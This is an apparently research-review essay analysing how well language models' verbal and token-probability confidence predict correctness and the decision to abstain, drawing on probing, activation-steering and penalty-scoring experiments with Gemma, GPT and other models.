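Suppose two answers both have a verbal confidence of 0.95, but one has a token-probability confidence of 0.9 and the other 0.4. The invented line used above predicts verbal confidences of 0.88 and 0.78, so the residuals are +0.07 and +0.17. The model gave both answers the same rating, but the one with weaker evidence has the higher residual. Whenever the line slopes upward, subtracting its prediction ranks answers with the same verbal confidence in reverse order of token probability.

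Gemma 4 31B's numerical ratings on MMLU-Pro, nearly all of which were 100, are the extreme case. If almost all answers are tied, the residual's AUROC should be close to one minus that of token-probability confidence, and it is:

| Outcome | Token-probability AUROC | One minus that value | Verbal residual's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.795 | 0.205 | 0.215 |
| Abstention | 0.820 | 0.180 | 0.177 |

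The token-probability figures are those after the reverse subtraction, which removed almost nothing. Gemma 4's verbal confidence hardly varied, so its residual in the last column is token-probability confidence with the sign reversed. The column therefore does not show that Gemma 4 was more likely to be wrong, and more likely to abstain, when its verbal confidence was unexpectedly high.

Kumaran identifies this set of ratings as degenerate and doesn't base the argument on it. But the same arithmetic affects any score with many ties, and verbal confidence usually has many. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that six models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values on a scale from 0 to 100. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that 87% to 97% of ratings were at the ceiling, so the AUROC depends on the few remaining answers.

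We can estimate how many ties it would take to explain the reversals in the ten-label ratings. A tied pair of one right and one wrong answer counts as one half in the original AUROC. After subtraction it counts as one only if the token probabilities had the pair in the wrong order. If $t$ is the share of such pairs that are tied and $A$ is the token-probability AUROC among them, the correctness AUROC falls by

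$$t\left(A-\tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

as long as the subtraction leaves the order of the other pairs alone. For Gemma 4's labels on SimpleQA, the AUROC fell from 0.533 to 0.410. If $A$ is close to the overall token-probability AUROC of 0.663, ties in about 75% of pairs would account for the whole drop. The other three pairs with values below 0.5 would need between about 48% and 76%.

Ties on that scale are plausible, because Gemma 4's labels on SimpleQA had a calibration error of 0.35, close to the 0.37 they would have had if the model had given every answer the top label.

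Ties can produce a reversal even when verbal confidence contains only evidence of correctness. Suppose token-probability confidence is calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1. The model reports 100% whenever that score is above 0.1 and 0% otherwise, and it abstains on the answers it rates 0%. The report is crude, but it contains no noise or decision component. The verbal rating predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, while its residual has an AUROC of only 0.35 for correctness but still predicts abstention perfectly.

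The fitting procedure guarantees that the residual has no linear correlation with token probability in this example. In that correlation, a few answers with very low residuals and low token probabilities offset many small reversals among the tied answers. AUROC depends only on how each pair is ordered, regardless of the size of the difference, so the many small reversals outweigh the few large differences.

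This weakens the claim that the reversal rules out the noisy-evidence account. It also makes the median correctness AUROC of 0.49 hard to interpret, since ties could hide some evidence of correctness that isn't in the token probabilities. The abstention finding is safer because token probabilities also predict abstention, so ties tend to lower the residual's abstention AUROC, and 0.64 may be an underestimate.

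Kumaran's joint regressions avoid the problem by using both kinds of confidence as predictors at once, without ranking answers by a residual. In these regressions, verbal confidence added little to the prediction of correctness and considerably more to the prediction of abstention. Another way to avoid the problem would be to compare answers with nearly equal token-probability confidence and check whether those with higher verbal ratings are right more often.

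### Two reviews of the same answer

Verbal confidence is also measured more like the decision to abstain than like token-probability confidence. Kumaran's prompts for both show the model its previous answer and ask for a short judgment of it. Token-probability confidence is measured earlier, while the model is choosing among the options and hasn't been shown a previous answer.

Anything that affects how a model reviews a displayed answer could therefore influence both its rating and its decision. For example, the model might defer to an answer labelled as its own, or find any option more plausible once it has been singled out. Psychologists call this problem common-method variance, meaning that two measurements agree partly because they were taken the same way. Kumaran doesn't test for it. Common-method variance would make the verbal residual predict abstention and explain why token-probability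 confidence doesn't show the same advantage, even if verbal confidence doesn't reflect commitment in any deeper sense.

There is some evidence that the way of asking matters a great deal. If verbal confidence had one stable decision component, it should appear whether the model answers with a label or a number. On SimpleQA, the residual's AUROC for abstention depended heavily on the format:

| Model | Ten labels | Number from 0 to 100 |
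|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.57 | 0.85 |

The low figure for Gemma 4's numbers is probably due to ties. For GPT-4o and Qwen, the number contained far more information about the decision to abstain than the label did, even though both were ratings of the same answer. The rank correlation between the two formats was only 0.36 to 0.51 on SimpleQA, and 0.03 for Gemma 3 on MMLU-Pro.

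*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) found even less agreement in five small Qwen2.5 models. The models gave a confidence number from 0 to 100, chose one of five confidence labels, and decided whether to answer or pass, where a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 2. The number and the label had a rank correlation of 0.126. The decision had a correlation of 0.247 with the label and −0.069 with the number. Most of the numbers were 90 or higher, and the models still passed on 27% of those questions, although the break-even confidence for answering under this scoring is 67%.

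These results count against a strong version of the shared-method objection, because asking for a verdict in words is not enough to make a rating and a decision agree. They also count against treating "verbal confidence" as a single quantity that always has the same components, since what a rating shares with the decision seems to depend on the model and the format.

### How to tell the accounts apart

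One useful experiment would be to ask a model many times for its confidence in the same answer. At temperature 0, repeating the prompt would normally return the same rating, so the experimenter would have to reword it or reorder the options. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that switching between equivalent prompts changed stated confidence enough to alter decisions based on a threshold.

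*Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) measured how much a model's confidence ratings varied when it was asked the same question repeatedly. For Claude, the average standard deviation was 0.021 on MMLU-Pro and 0.127 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Adding the ratings to a score based on the model's reasoning raised the AUROC for correctness by 0.112 on MMLU-Pro, where the ratings were stable, but by only 0.006 on GPQA. This suggests that verbal confidence can look uninformative partly because its measurement is unstable, though two cases can't establish a rule.

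Averaging a model's confidence ratings over many wordings of the prompt would remove errors specific to one wording. If the part of the average not explained by correctness still predicted whether the model abstains, whatever the ratings and the decision share would have to be stable across wordings. It could be a readiness to answer, but it could also be a consistent misjudgement of whether the answer is right, because averaging removes neither.

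Changing the stakes could show whether stated confidence reflects a judgement of correctness or a readiness to commit. The prompt that asks for confidence would also state the penalty for a wrong answer. A higher penalty doesn't change the chance that an existing answer is right, so a judgement of correctness should stay the same, even if it is a bad one, while a readiness to commit should fall. The penalty has to be stated before the model reports its confidence, because introducing it only when the model decides whether to answer would move the cut-off for answering under both accounts.

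An experimenter could also give the model a reliable document about the question before asking for its confidence rating and its decision whether to answer or abstain. If the residual reflects a misjudgement, the document should shrink it and bring both closer to the truth. A component unrelated to correctness should remain.

Finally, the same answer could be presented as coming from another model. A judgement that the answer is correct should carry over to the new decision, as should most errors of method, but a readiness to stand behind one's own answer should not. Another model's confidence in the answer would be a further control, because Moran found that models rank factual questions in much the same way. If it predicted the first model's abstentions just as accurately as the first model's own residual did, the extra component would mostly reflect how language models in general respond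 to the question.

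## What the model's internal states show

When a model's weights are public, researchers can study its confidence inside the network as well as in its replies. Three 2026 Google DeepMind studies of Gemma models found that a model evaluates its answer before anyone asks how confident it is, and that its internal state at that point predicts abstention much better than correctness. Changing internal states also changes how often the model abstains. These results show that the decision to abstain has an internal source, but not whether that source is a readiness to commit to an answer or a flawed judgement of correctness.

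### Probes and steering

A language model is a stack of layers (Gemma 3 27B has 62). At each token it keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer uses the list to compute an amount to add to each number. The list at a given token and layer is the model's internal state. It depends only on the text up to and including that token, because these models process text from left to right.

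A linear probe tests whether a model's internal state contains certain information. A researcher records the state on many questions and fits a weight to each number in the state, so that the weighted sum separates, for example, questions the model later abstained on from those it answered. The sum works like a confidence score, and its AUROC on questions left out of the fitting indicates how much of this information the state contains. A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information.

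Activation steering tests whether an internal state affects behaviour. The researcher averages the model's states on high-confidence questions and subtracts its average state on low-confidence questions. The difference is a direction in the space of possible states. Adding a multiple of it while the model handles a new question should make the model act as if it were more confident, and subtracting it should do the opposite.

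### When the stated confidence forms

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* tested whether a model works out its confidence only when asked, by looking back at the question and answer, or evaluates the answer as soon as it has processed it and retrieves that evaluation later. The tests used Gemma 3 27B, mainly on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-text answers. The prompt contained the question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, instructions for choosing one of ten confidence labels, and a final colon after which the model gave its label.

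Steering at the line break raised or lowered the model's confidence rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Because the line break comes before any mention of confidence, this suggests that the model starts evaluating its answer before it is asked to. Steering at the final colon had the most effect at layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token just after the line break had none.

The researchers also moved the model's internal state at the line break from one question to another. Giving a high-rated question the state from a low-rated one lowered its confidence rating, and the reverse swap raised it. These changes were larger than those from swaps between questions with similar ratings, which measured the disruption any transplant causes. The state therefore carries information about confidence, not only about the answer.

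To trace how the evaluation moves between tokens, the researchers blocked attention between particular tokens. In a shortened prompt, blocking the final colon's attention to the line break changed up to 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% for a control token. Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer at earlier layers changed about 20% of ratings. This suggests that the evaluation passes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

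The effects are modest, though, and in the full ten-label prompt, cutting the colon off from the line break made no difference. The researchers suggest that the hundred or more tokens in between also carry the information. They call early evaluation the dominant route to a rating but do not rule out others.

The model retrieves more than its token probabilities. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in ratings, and the state at the line break explained a further 38%. Steering at the last token before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token, did not change the rating.

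These findings affect how to read Kumaran's comparison of confidence ratings and decisions, because the prompts for the two are identical through the end of the model's earlier answer. A model that reads from left to right is therefore in the same state at that point with either prompt. If it has evaluated the answer by then, the rating and the decision both start from that evaluation, including any mistake in it.

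### Predicting the decision from the state after the answer

Kumaran recorded the internal state of Gemma 4 31B just after its answer to each of 2,000 SimpleQA questions, using a prompt that did not mention abstaining. One probe predicted whether the model would later abstain, and another predicted whether the answer was correct. Kumaran did the same with Gemma 3 27B and, as a control, also probed Gemma 4 at the last token of the question, before the answer options. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer.

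| Model and position | Later decision | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, just after the answer | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3, just after the answer | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 4, end of the question | 0.68 | 0.53 |

The state also predicted decisions better than the model's confidence scores did. For Gemma 4, a combination of both verbal ratings and token-probability confidence had an AUROC of about 0.82. For Gemma 3, Kumaran reports 0.65 for the same combination but, elsewhere in the paper, 0.79 for the verbal labels alone, so the probe's advantage in Gemma 3 is probably closer to 0.16 than to the reported 0.30.

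Kumaran then found that the two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular. The cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was −0.01 in Gemma 4 and about −0.03 in Gemma 3. The decision probe's scores also fell into two clusters. In Gemma 4, the smaller cluster held 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% on which the model abstained.

Kumaran concludes that the state after the answer is mainly one of "commit-readiness", organised around the coming decision and largely separate from correctness.

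### Why the decision should be easier to predict

We should expect a large difference between the two probes in almost any model. The instructions at the end of the decision prompt are the same for every question. Only the question, the options and the answer vary, and the model has processed all three by the time Kumaran records its state. Gemma also ran at temperature 0, so no randomness enters afterwards. The decision is therefore a fixed function of text the model has already processed, and the probe's input comes from the same network that will compute the decision.

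Correctness depends on facts outside the model, such as who won an award in 2010. If the model's state reliably revealed these facts, the model could usually have chosen the right option. Gemma 4's correctness probe had an AUROC of 0.66, the same as its token-probability confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work in which other probes had similar AUROCs, from 0.6 to 0.8, on questions where verbal confidence was near chance.

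An internal state that held only an accurate estimate of correctness could still predict abstention better than it predicts correctness. For example, if calibrated scores are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 and the model abstains whenever its score falls below a fixed cut-off, the gap is 0.28, the same as between Gemma 4's two probes.

It would be useful to compare Kumaran's result with that of a probe for an unrelated judgement, such as whether the model would call the question interesting. If that probe also reached 0.94, Kumaran's result would mostly show that a network's state predicts its later outputs.

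The control position, at the end of the question, comes before both the options and the model's answer. The rise from 0.68 to 0.94 could come from reading either, so it doesn't show that the signal appears only after the model answers. In their earlier study of Gemma 3, Kumaran and colleagues probed the last token before the answer, when the model had read the options but not yet chosen. The state there explained 39% of the variation in verbal confidence and 58% of the variation in token-probability confidence, while the state at the end of the question explained almost none of either. So in a multiple-choice test, much of the information behind the model's confidence is available before it answers.

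This need not conflict with the TriviaQA experiments, in which steering just before the answer had no effect on the rating. TriviaQA questions have no answer options, so the prompt contains no candidate answers for the model to evaluate. A probe can also detect information at a token where steering has no effect, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* found at several positions.

### Perpendicular directions and two clusters

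The near-zero cosines look like stronger evidence for Kumaran's reading. If a single estimate of correctness determined both outcomes, the two probes should learn nearly the same direction, given enough data.

However, almost any two directions are close to perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. For random directions in $d$ dimensions, the cosine averages 0, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.014 when $d$ is 5,000. The two probes' directions are not random, but they are noisy, because each probe has several thousand weights fitted on at most 2,000 answers. Noise pulls the cosine towards zero even if the true directions are similar. This effect should be especially strong for the correctness probe, which had little signal to fit.

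Kumaran could check whether the cosine of −0.01 between the correctness and decision probes is meaningful by fitting two correctness probes on separate halves of the questions. If those two probes were also nearly perpendicular, we could conclude very little from the −0.01.

Abstention and correctness were also almost unrelated in Gemma 4's behaviour. It abstained on 14.1% of its correct answers and 16.9% of its wrong ones, so there is little reason to expect probes for the two to share a direction. The two were more closely related in Gemma 3, at 62.2% and 75.1%, so the near-zero cosine between its probes is a little more informative.

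The clusters partly follow from the high AUROC. If the scores for committed and withheld answers each follow a bell curve with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.95 means that the two averages are about 2.3 standard deviations apart, which can easily produce separate peaks. Kumaran measured a separation of 2.2 between the clusters in Gemma 3, close to what the AUROC alone implies. In Gemma 4 the separation was 3.1, compared with an implied 2.2, so the clusters there may be evidence of something beyond the AUROC. They suggest that Gemma 4's decision is largely settled by the end of the answer. But a model that had already compared an estimate of correctness with a cut-off would also produce two clusters.

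### Steering Gemma 3 towards and away from abstaining

Probes can't show that an internal state affects the decision to abstain, so Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3's internal states toward low or high confidence while it chose among four answers and a fifth option, to abstain. Gemma 3 abstained on 28.2% of 500 questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering toward low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering toward high confidence.

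Steering changed how often the model answered much more than how accurate its answers were. Between the two steering extremes, coverage rose from 33.5% to 93%, while accuracy when answering fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. Withholding two-thirds of the answers therefore raised accuracy by only 5.5 percentage points compared with answering nearly everything, so the model remained poor at choosing which answers to withhold.

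The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the intermediate steps that might produce it. They attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift in confidence from the abstain option to the real options, and 26.2% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. Adding question difficulty to the analysis raised the confidence shift's share to 71.0%. The two steps left some of the effect unexplained, and the shares don't add up exactly because the model is nonlinear.

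The larger share is hard to interpret because the measure of confidence is almost the same thing as the decision. Gemma 3 always picked the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the abstain option was more probable than the most probable real answer. The researchers measured the shift in confidence as the change in the difference between these two probabilities, so a shift that reverses the sign of the difference is itself a change of decision.

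They also built the steering direction from the same difference, by contrasting 25 questions on which the best answer was much more probable than the abstain option with 25 on which it was only slightly more probable. The abstain option's average probability was 0.12 in the first group and 0.27 in the second, so the direction includes a tendency to abstain as well as confidence in the answer. Adding the direction could change how often the model abstains through either one.

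The experiment shows that changes along one internal direction can move the abstention rate across most of its range. It provides little evidence about verbal confidence, which was not used to build the direction.

### Steering with verbal confidence alone

Kumaran's later experiment with Gemma 4 avoids part of this problem, because it takes its directions from states recorded before any mention of abstaining. One direction, $v$, is the difference between the average states for the 100 answers with the highest verbal confidence and the 100 with the lowest. Another, $l$, does the same for token-probability confidence. Their cosine was between 0.35 and 0.48 at the layers Kumaran steered, so they overlapped. Kumaran removed the overlap by computing

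$$v_{\perp} = v - (v\cdot\hat{l})\,\hat{l},$$

where $\hat{l}$ is $l$ scaled to length 1. The result, $v_{\perp}$, is the part of the verbal-confidence direction that is perpendicular to the token-probability direction.

Steering towards low confidence along $v_{\perp}$ raised abstention on 200 test questions. Steering towards high confidence lowered it less, which Kumaran attributes to Gemma 4's already low abstention rate. The decision to abstain therefore responds to something in the verbal-confidence direction that is absent from the token-probability direction.

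When Kumaran removed the verbal part from the token-probability direction and steered along the remainder, abstention also shifted. So the verbal-confidence direction is not the only one that can change the decision, and this experiment gives no reason to call one direction a signal of commitment and the other a signal of evidence.

Removing the overlap has the same limitation as subtracting token-probability confidence from the ratings. It removes only one direction, so a misjudgement of correctness could remain in $v_{\perp}$ and affect the decision.

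Kumaran did not try this with Gemma 3, because its directions for verbal and token-probability confidence had a cosine of about 0.80 at the layer where the decision was easiest to predict. With so much overlap, what remains after the subtraction is hard to interpret. The overlap also means that the clearer separation in Gemma 4 may not hold for models in general.

### Controls the steering experiments lack

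A large enough change to a model's state might alter its decisions whatever the direction, so the standard check is to steer along random directions of the same length. Neither steering study describes this check in its methods, and both used the unsteered model as their baseline. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* guarded against this problem better by repeating its interventions at neighbouring tokens and checking that the altered states stayed within the normal variation between questions.

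The missing check matters less for the Gemma 3 result than for the Gemma 4 one. In Gemma 3, steering in opposite directions had opposite effects that grew steadily with strength, which general disruption would be unlikely to cause. In Gemma 4, Kumaran's steering added a change equal to 12% of the size of the model's state, twice the maximum in the Gemma 3 study, and the clear effect was a rise in abstention. The decision prompt calls for abstention unless an answer is clearly correct, so any disturbance that made the options harder to assess might also increase abstention.

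Kumaran also took the steering directions from the state just after the answer but added them at the last token of the decision prompt. The experiment never changed the state that the probes had read, so it can't show that this state causes the decision. A more direct test would adapt the swap from the TriviaQA experiments. While the model processes the decision prompt, the researcher would replace its state just after the answer with the corresponding state from another question that has a different verbal rating but the same token-probability confidence. If the model's decisions followed the transplanted rating, and swaps between questions with equal ratings had little effect, the state after the answer would be a cause of abstention.

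## When the decision does not follow confidence

Under a fixed prompt, a model's confidence predicts fairly well which answers it will withhold, and steering its internal states changes how many it withholds. A useful model should also withhold more answers when the penalty for mistakes is higher. In one 2026 experiment, ten models hardly reacted to much higher penalties, even when their stated confidence was too low to justify answering. Other experiments changed how often models abstained by rewarding abstention or giving the model an explicit cut-off.

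### The best rule for a known penalty

When a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $c$ points, the break-even cut-off is $c/(1+c)$. Rewriting the expected score of an answer with probability $p$ of being right shows what it costs to ignore this cut-off:

$$p-(1-p)\,c=(1+c)\left(p-\frac{c}{1+c}\right).$$

The cut-off is 0.5 when $c=1$, 0.91 when $c=10$ and 0.99 when $c=100$. Answering when the chance of being right is 0.2 below the cut-off loses 0.4 points on average when $c=1$ and about 20 points when $c=100$.

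Paying the model to abstain moves the cut-off too. If a right answer earns $R$ and an abstention earns $g$, committing is better when

$$p>\frac{c+g}{R+c}.$$

With $R=1$, $c=1$ and $g=0.4$, for example, the cut-off is 0.7.

### Ten models under a rising penalty

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, used the first of these scoring rules, with penalties of up to 100. They stated the penalty in the prompt, let the model answer or abstain, and asked for its confidence in the same reply. The prompt did not mention the cut-off, so the model had to work it out. They tested ten models released in 2025 on GPQA, on grade-school arithmetic problems (GSM8K) and on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions.

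Neither abstention nor stated confidence changed much as the penalty rose. The table gives results for five of the models on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are divided by $1+c$, and a model that always abstained would score 0.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the rule | Score from its own decisions | Score from applying the rule to its stated confidence |
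|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.51 | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.91 | 15% | −0.85 | −0.17 |

Across all ten models, the average score was −0.73 with the models' own decisions and −0.19 with the rule. At a penalty of 100, a score of −0.73 is a loss of about 74 points per question.

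GPT-5 nano must have abstained on roughly a fifth of the HLE questions, so Wang and colleagues are not quite right that the models almost never abstained. Under the rule, it should have abstained nearly every time, and 19% of its decisions followed the rule. On GPQA, only 0.5% of its decisions followed the rule at these penalties, so it answered nearly every question, with an average stated confidence of 0.68.

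The rule's advantage on HLE is limited evidence of the quality of stated confidence, because much of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. All ten models still scored below 0 with the rule, so always abstaining would have been better. On GPQA, three models scored above 0 with the rule, but by less than 0.01. On the arithmetic problems, the rule slightly lowered GPT-5 nano's score because the model's stated confidence was too low.

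Not all of the models had useful confidence to ignore. Wang and colleagues dropped the least confident answers step by step and averaged the accuracy of the remaining answers across the steps. If confidence were random, this average would equal overall accuracy. For Gemini 3 Flash on HLE, the average was 0.53, while the published scores imply an accuracy of at most 0.47, so its confidence helped to rank its answers. GPT-4.1 mini had an average of 0.05 and an accuracy of about 0.07, so its confidence was no better than random. Gemini 3 Flash is therefore a much better example of a model that has useful information but doesn't use it.

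The prompt's wording may explain some of the reluctance to abstain. It told the model to "provide your best answer" and mentioned abstaining only as part of the scoring. A second version also told the model to use its confidence to decide, and to abstain if it was not confident enough. The results were almost the same, although this version still asked for the best answer.

Wang and colleagues also point out that a model's stated confidence may not match its internal estimate. A model whose internal estimate was above 99% for nearly every answer would answer at every one of these penalties. Its decisions would then follow its internal confidence, which would be badly inflated in a way the stated figures don't show.

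### Payoffs that did change decisions

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) got a clear response from one of the same models with a prompt that offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". In the same prompt, they asked for a confidence figure and listed five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. After abstaining, the model gave its best guess, so the researchers could check the answer it had withheld.

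PopQA is a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. With the payoffs, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and got 36% of those wrong. Without them, it answered 76% and got 43% of those wrong. The payoffs led it to abstain more, and on questions it was more likely than average to get wrong.

The researchers then multiplied one payoff at a time by 100. The best cut-offs in the table follow from the formula above, and the shares answered follow from the error rates that Zong and colleagues report.

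| Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Best cut-off | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.70 | 69% | 41.8% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.01 | 75% | 44.5% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 0.99 | 69% | 42.5% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | always abstain | 43% | 28.5% |

(These runs seem to have left out the five principles, which would explain why the first row has 69% rather than 56%.)

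A penalty of 100 should have stopped GPT-5 mini from answering almost anything it wasn't certain of, but it answered as many questions as before. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' results. The large reward for abstaining had an effect, but the model still answered 43% of the questions when saying "I don't know" would have earned it 40 points for each. It seems to react to how attractive the prompt makes abstaining sound, without working out the cut-off that the payoffs imply.

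Other results in the same study fit this interpretation. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, adding the five principles improved the choice of which answers to withhold more than adding the reward for abstaining did, although the principles contain no information about rewards or penalties. When a prompt only told the models to say "I don't know" if they truly didn't know, Gemini answered 70% of the PopQA questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama 0.2%.

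GPT-5 mini also used its confidence less well than an outside rule could. Zong and colleagues used a prompt without payoffs or principles, ranked GPT-5 mini's answers by stated confidence and kept the top 56%. Of these, 32% were wrong, compared with 36% when the model chose which questions to answer under the full prompt. The other two models' own choices under the full prompt were better than the ranking, and clearly better for Llama.

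### Giving the model the cut-off

A model might ignore a penalty because it doesn't convert it into a confidence cut-off. In the last phase of their SimpleQA study, Kumaran and colleagues removed the need for this step by stating the cut-off in the prompt. They told four models to rate their confidence silently from 0 to 100, answer if it was above $T$%, and otherwise choose a fifth option, which meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. They asked the same 1,000 questions at different values of $T$ between 0 and 100.

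All four models abstained more as $T$ rose. The researchers fitted a logistic curve to each model's decisions, using $T$, question difficulty and the token-probability confidence they had measured earlier, when the model could not abstain. They used each curve to find the value of $T$ at which the model was equally likely to answer or abstain. If a model followed the instruction exactly, it would switch from answering to abstaining at $T = 80$ for an answer with 80% confidence. The last two columns below give the abstention rates that the fitted curves imply at the lowest and highest $T$, where such a model would abstain 0% and 100% of the time.

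| Model | Even split at 80% confidence | Abstention when $T=0$ | Abstention when $T=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $T\approx46$ | 18% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 27B | $T\approx54$ | 4% | 94% |
| Qwen 80B | $T\approx67$ | 9% | 75% |
| DeepSeek 671B | $T\approx76$ | 13% | 65% |

DeepSeek comes closest to switching between answering and abstaining at the right point, but it also switches the most gradually. It would still answer about a third of the time if told to answer only when more than 100% confident. Some of this gradualness may come from random sampling, which the researchers used only for DeepSeek.

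GPT-4o's even split between answering and abstaining at a cut-off of 46 looks like excessive caution, since it often withheld answers whose confidence was well above the cut-off. But the 80% confidence is a rescaled token probability, and the prompt told GPT-4o to use its own estimate, which nobody measured. If that estimate was usually lower than 80%, some of the extra abstentions followed the instruction. A lower estimate can't easily explain why GPT-4o would still withhold 18% of such answers when $T$ was 0, because almost any estimate is above 0.

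Following the cut-off made GPT-4o only slightly more accurate. Each 10-point increase in $T$ raised its accuracy on the questions it answered by about 1.1 percentage points.

Gemma 3 responded to $T$ only after the researchers reworded the prompt. With the prompt used for the other models, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until $T$ reached 80 and on about 34% at higher values, but $T$ had no reliable effect overall. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at $T=100$. The researchers used the one that produced 100% abstention, so Gemma's row in the table shows its behaviour under a prompt selected for making it abstain at $T=100$.

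They also left out Llama 3.1 70B entirely, which had abstained on only 4% of questions in an earlier phase, when models could abstain but had no stated cut-off. The finding that confidence governs abstention therefore applies to models that abstain reasonably often, and to prompts that get them to do so.

### Ranking answers and placing the cut-off

Confidence predicts abstention very well in some experiments, while models respond very poorly to penalties in others. These findings are compatible because the abstention AUROC measures only whether withheld answers have lower confidence than committed ones, not whether the cut-off between them is in the right place.

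Suppose a model has accurate confidence, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and commits to every answer above 0.2 whatever the penalty. Its abstention AUROC is 1 and its decision–truth gap is +0.17 at every penalty. Its score is another matter:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Best cut-off | Points per 100 questions with the cut-off at 0.2 | With the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 16 | 25 |
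| 9 | 0.90 | −240 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.99 | −3,152 | 0.5 |

This model always withholds the answers most likely to be wrong, but when penalties are high it withholds far too few. A developer could fix this by applying a different cut-off outside the model.

In the phase with stated cut-offs, Kumaran and colleagues predicted which answers each model would withhold more accurately when they added its verbal confidence, collected before they mentioned abstention, to $T$ and token probabilities. The improvement was barely present for DeepSeek. The same models still switched between answering and abstaining at the wrong values of $T$.

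The prompts also differ in how strongly they push the model to abstain. When Kumaran and colleagues let models abstain freely, they warned them that some questions might have no correct option, which was untrue, and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Wang and colleagues asked for the best answer. Models abstained a good deal under the first prompt and little under the second, as we would expect if they respond more to such cues than to numerical penalties. But the studies also used different questions and mostly different models, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the wording.

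### Questions with no valid answer

Moving a confidence cut-off can't help when a model is about equally confident in the answers it should give and the ones it should withhold. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found this problem with questions that have no valid answer. Abstention here can include more than withholding an answer. For example, Kirichenko and colleagues' grading instructions also treat pointing out a problem with the question as abstaining.

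Wagner tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on a benchmark that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. He trained a simple classifier on the models' confidence, measured from the token probabilities of each answer. The classifier distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84, but it distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67. A classifier trained on the models' internal states reached 0.97 to 0.99 at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions.

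That last result is less impressive than it looks because the two kinds of question use different vocabulary, and a classifier that saw only the words reached 0.87. Wagner therefore also used real questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false assumption. Answer confidence was close to useless on these questions, at 0.50 to 0.58, and the words alone gave 0.59. Internal states still gave 0.69 to 0.73. Asking the models directly whether the question was sound gave 0.64 to 0.67 for four of them and 0.43 for the fifth.

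The models may be confident in these answers because they can write a fluent reply that accepts the false assumption. Only one model was tested on questions about invented countries. It did hesitate on those, and its answer confidence separated the two groups well, with an AUROC of 0.90.

Telling a model to look for false assumptions changed how often it objected much more than how accurately it did so. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.1 8B explicitly challenged none of 120 false assumptions. With the instruction, it challenged 74% of them but also 57% of 120 sound questions. Qwen2.5 7B, given the same instruction, challenged 76% of the false assumptions and 78% of the sound questions, which is no better than objecting at random.

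Wagner then gave the instruction only when a classifier on Llama's internal states flagged the question. Llama now challenged 42% of the false assumptions and 14% of the sound questions. The share of challenges that were justified, which is the usual definition of precision, rose from 56% to 75%. This is a useful gain, though smaller than the rough tripling of precision that Wagner describes. Llama's internal states therefore contained information that it did not use when it followed the instruction without the classifier. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar failure in reasoning models, whose internal states register that a problem can't be solved but whose answers often leave this out.

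These results support using two cut-offs, one for whether the question can be answered and one for whether the answer is likely to be right. In Wagner's test with Llama, using both kept 75% of the correct answers, while a cut-off on answer confidence alone kept 31% under the same limits on errors. The test set contained only 16 correct answers, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain. All five models were also small, and larger ones may judge their questions better.

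### Stated confidence when the stakes change

If verbal confidence expresses a model's readiness to commit to an answer, it should fall when the penalty for wrong answers rises, but not if it is a judgement of correctness. Wang and colleagues found that it stayed about the same, which seems to support the view that it is a judgement of correctness.

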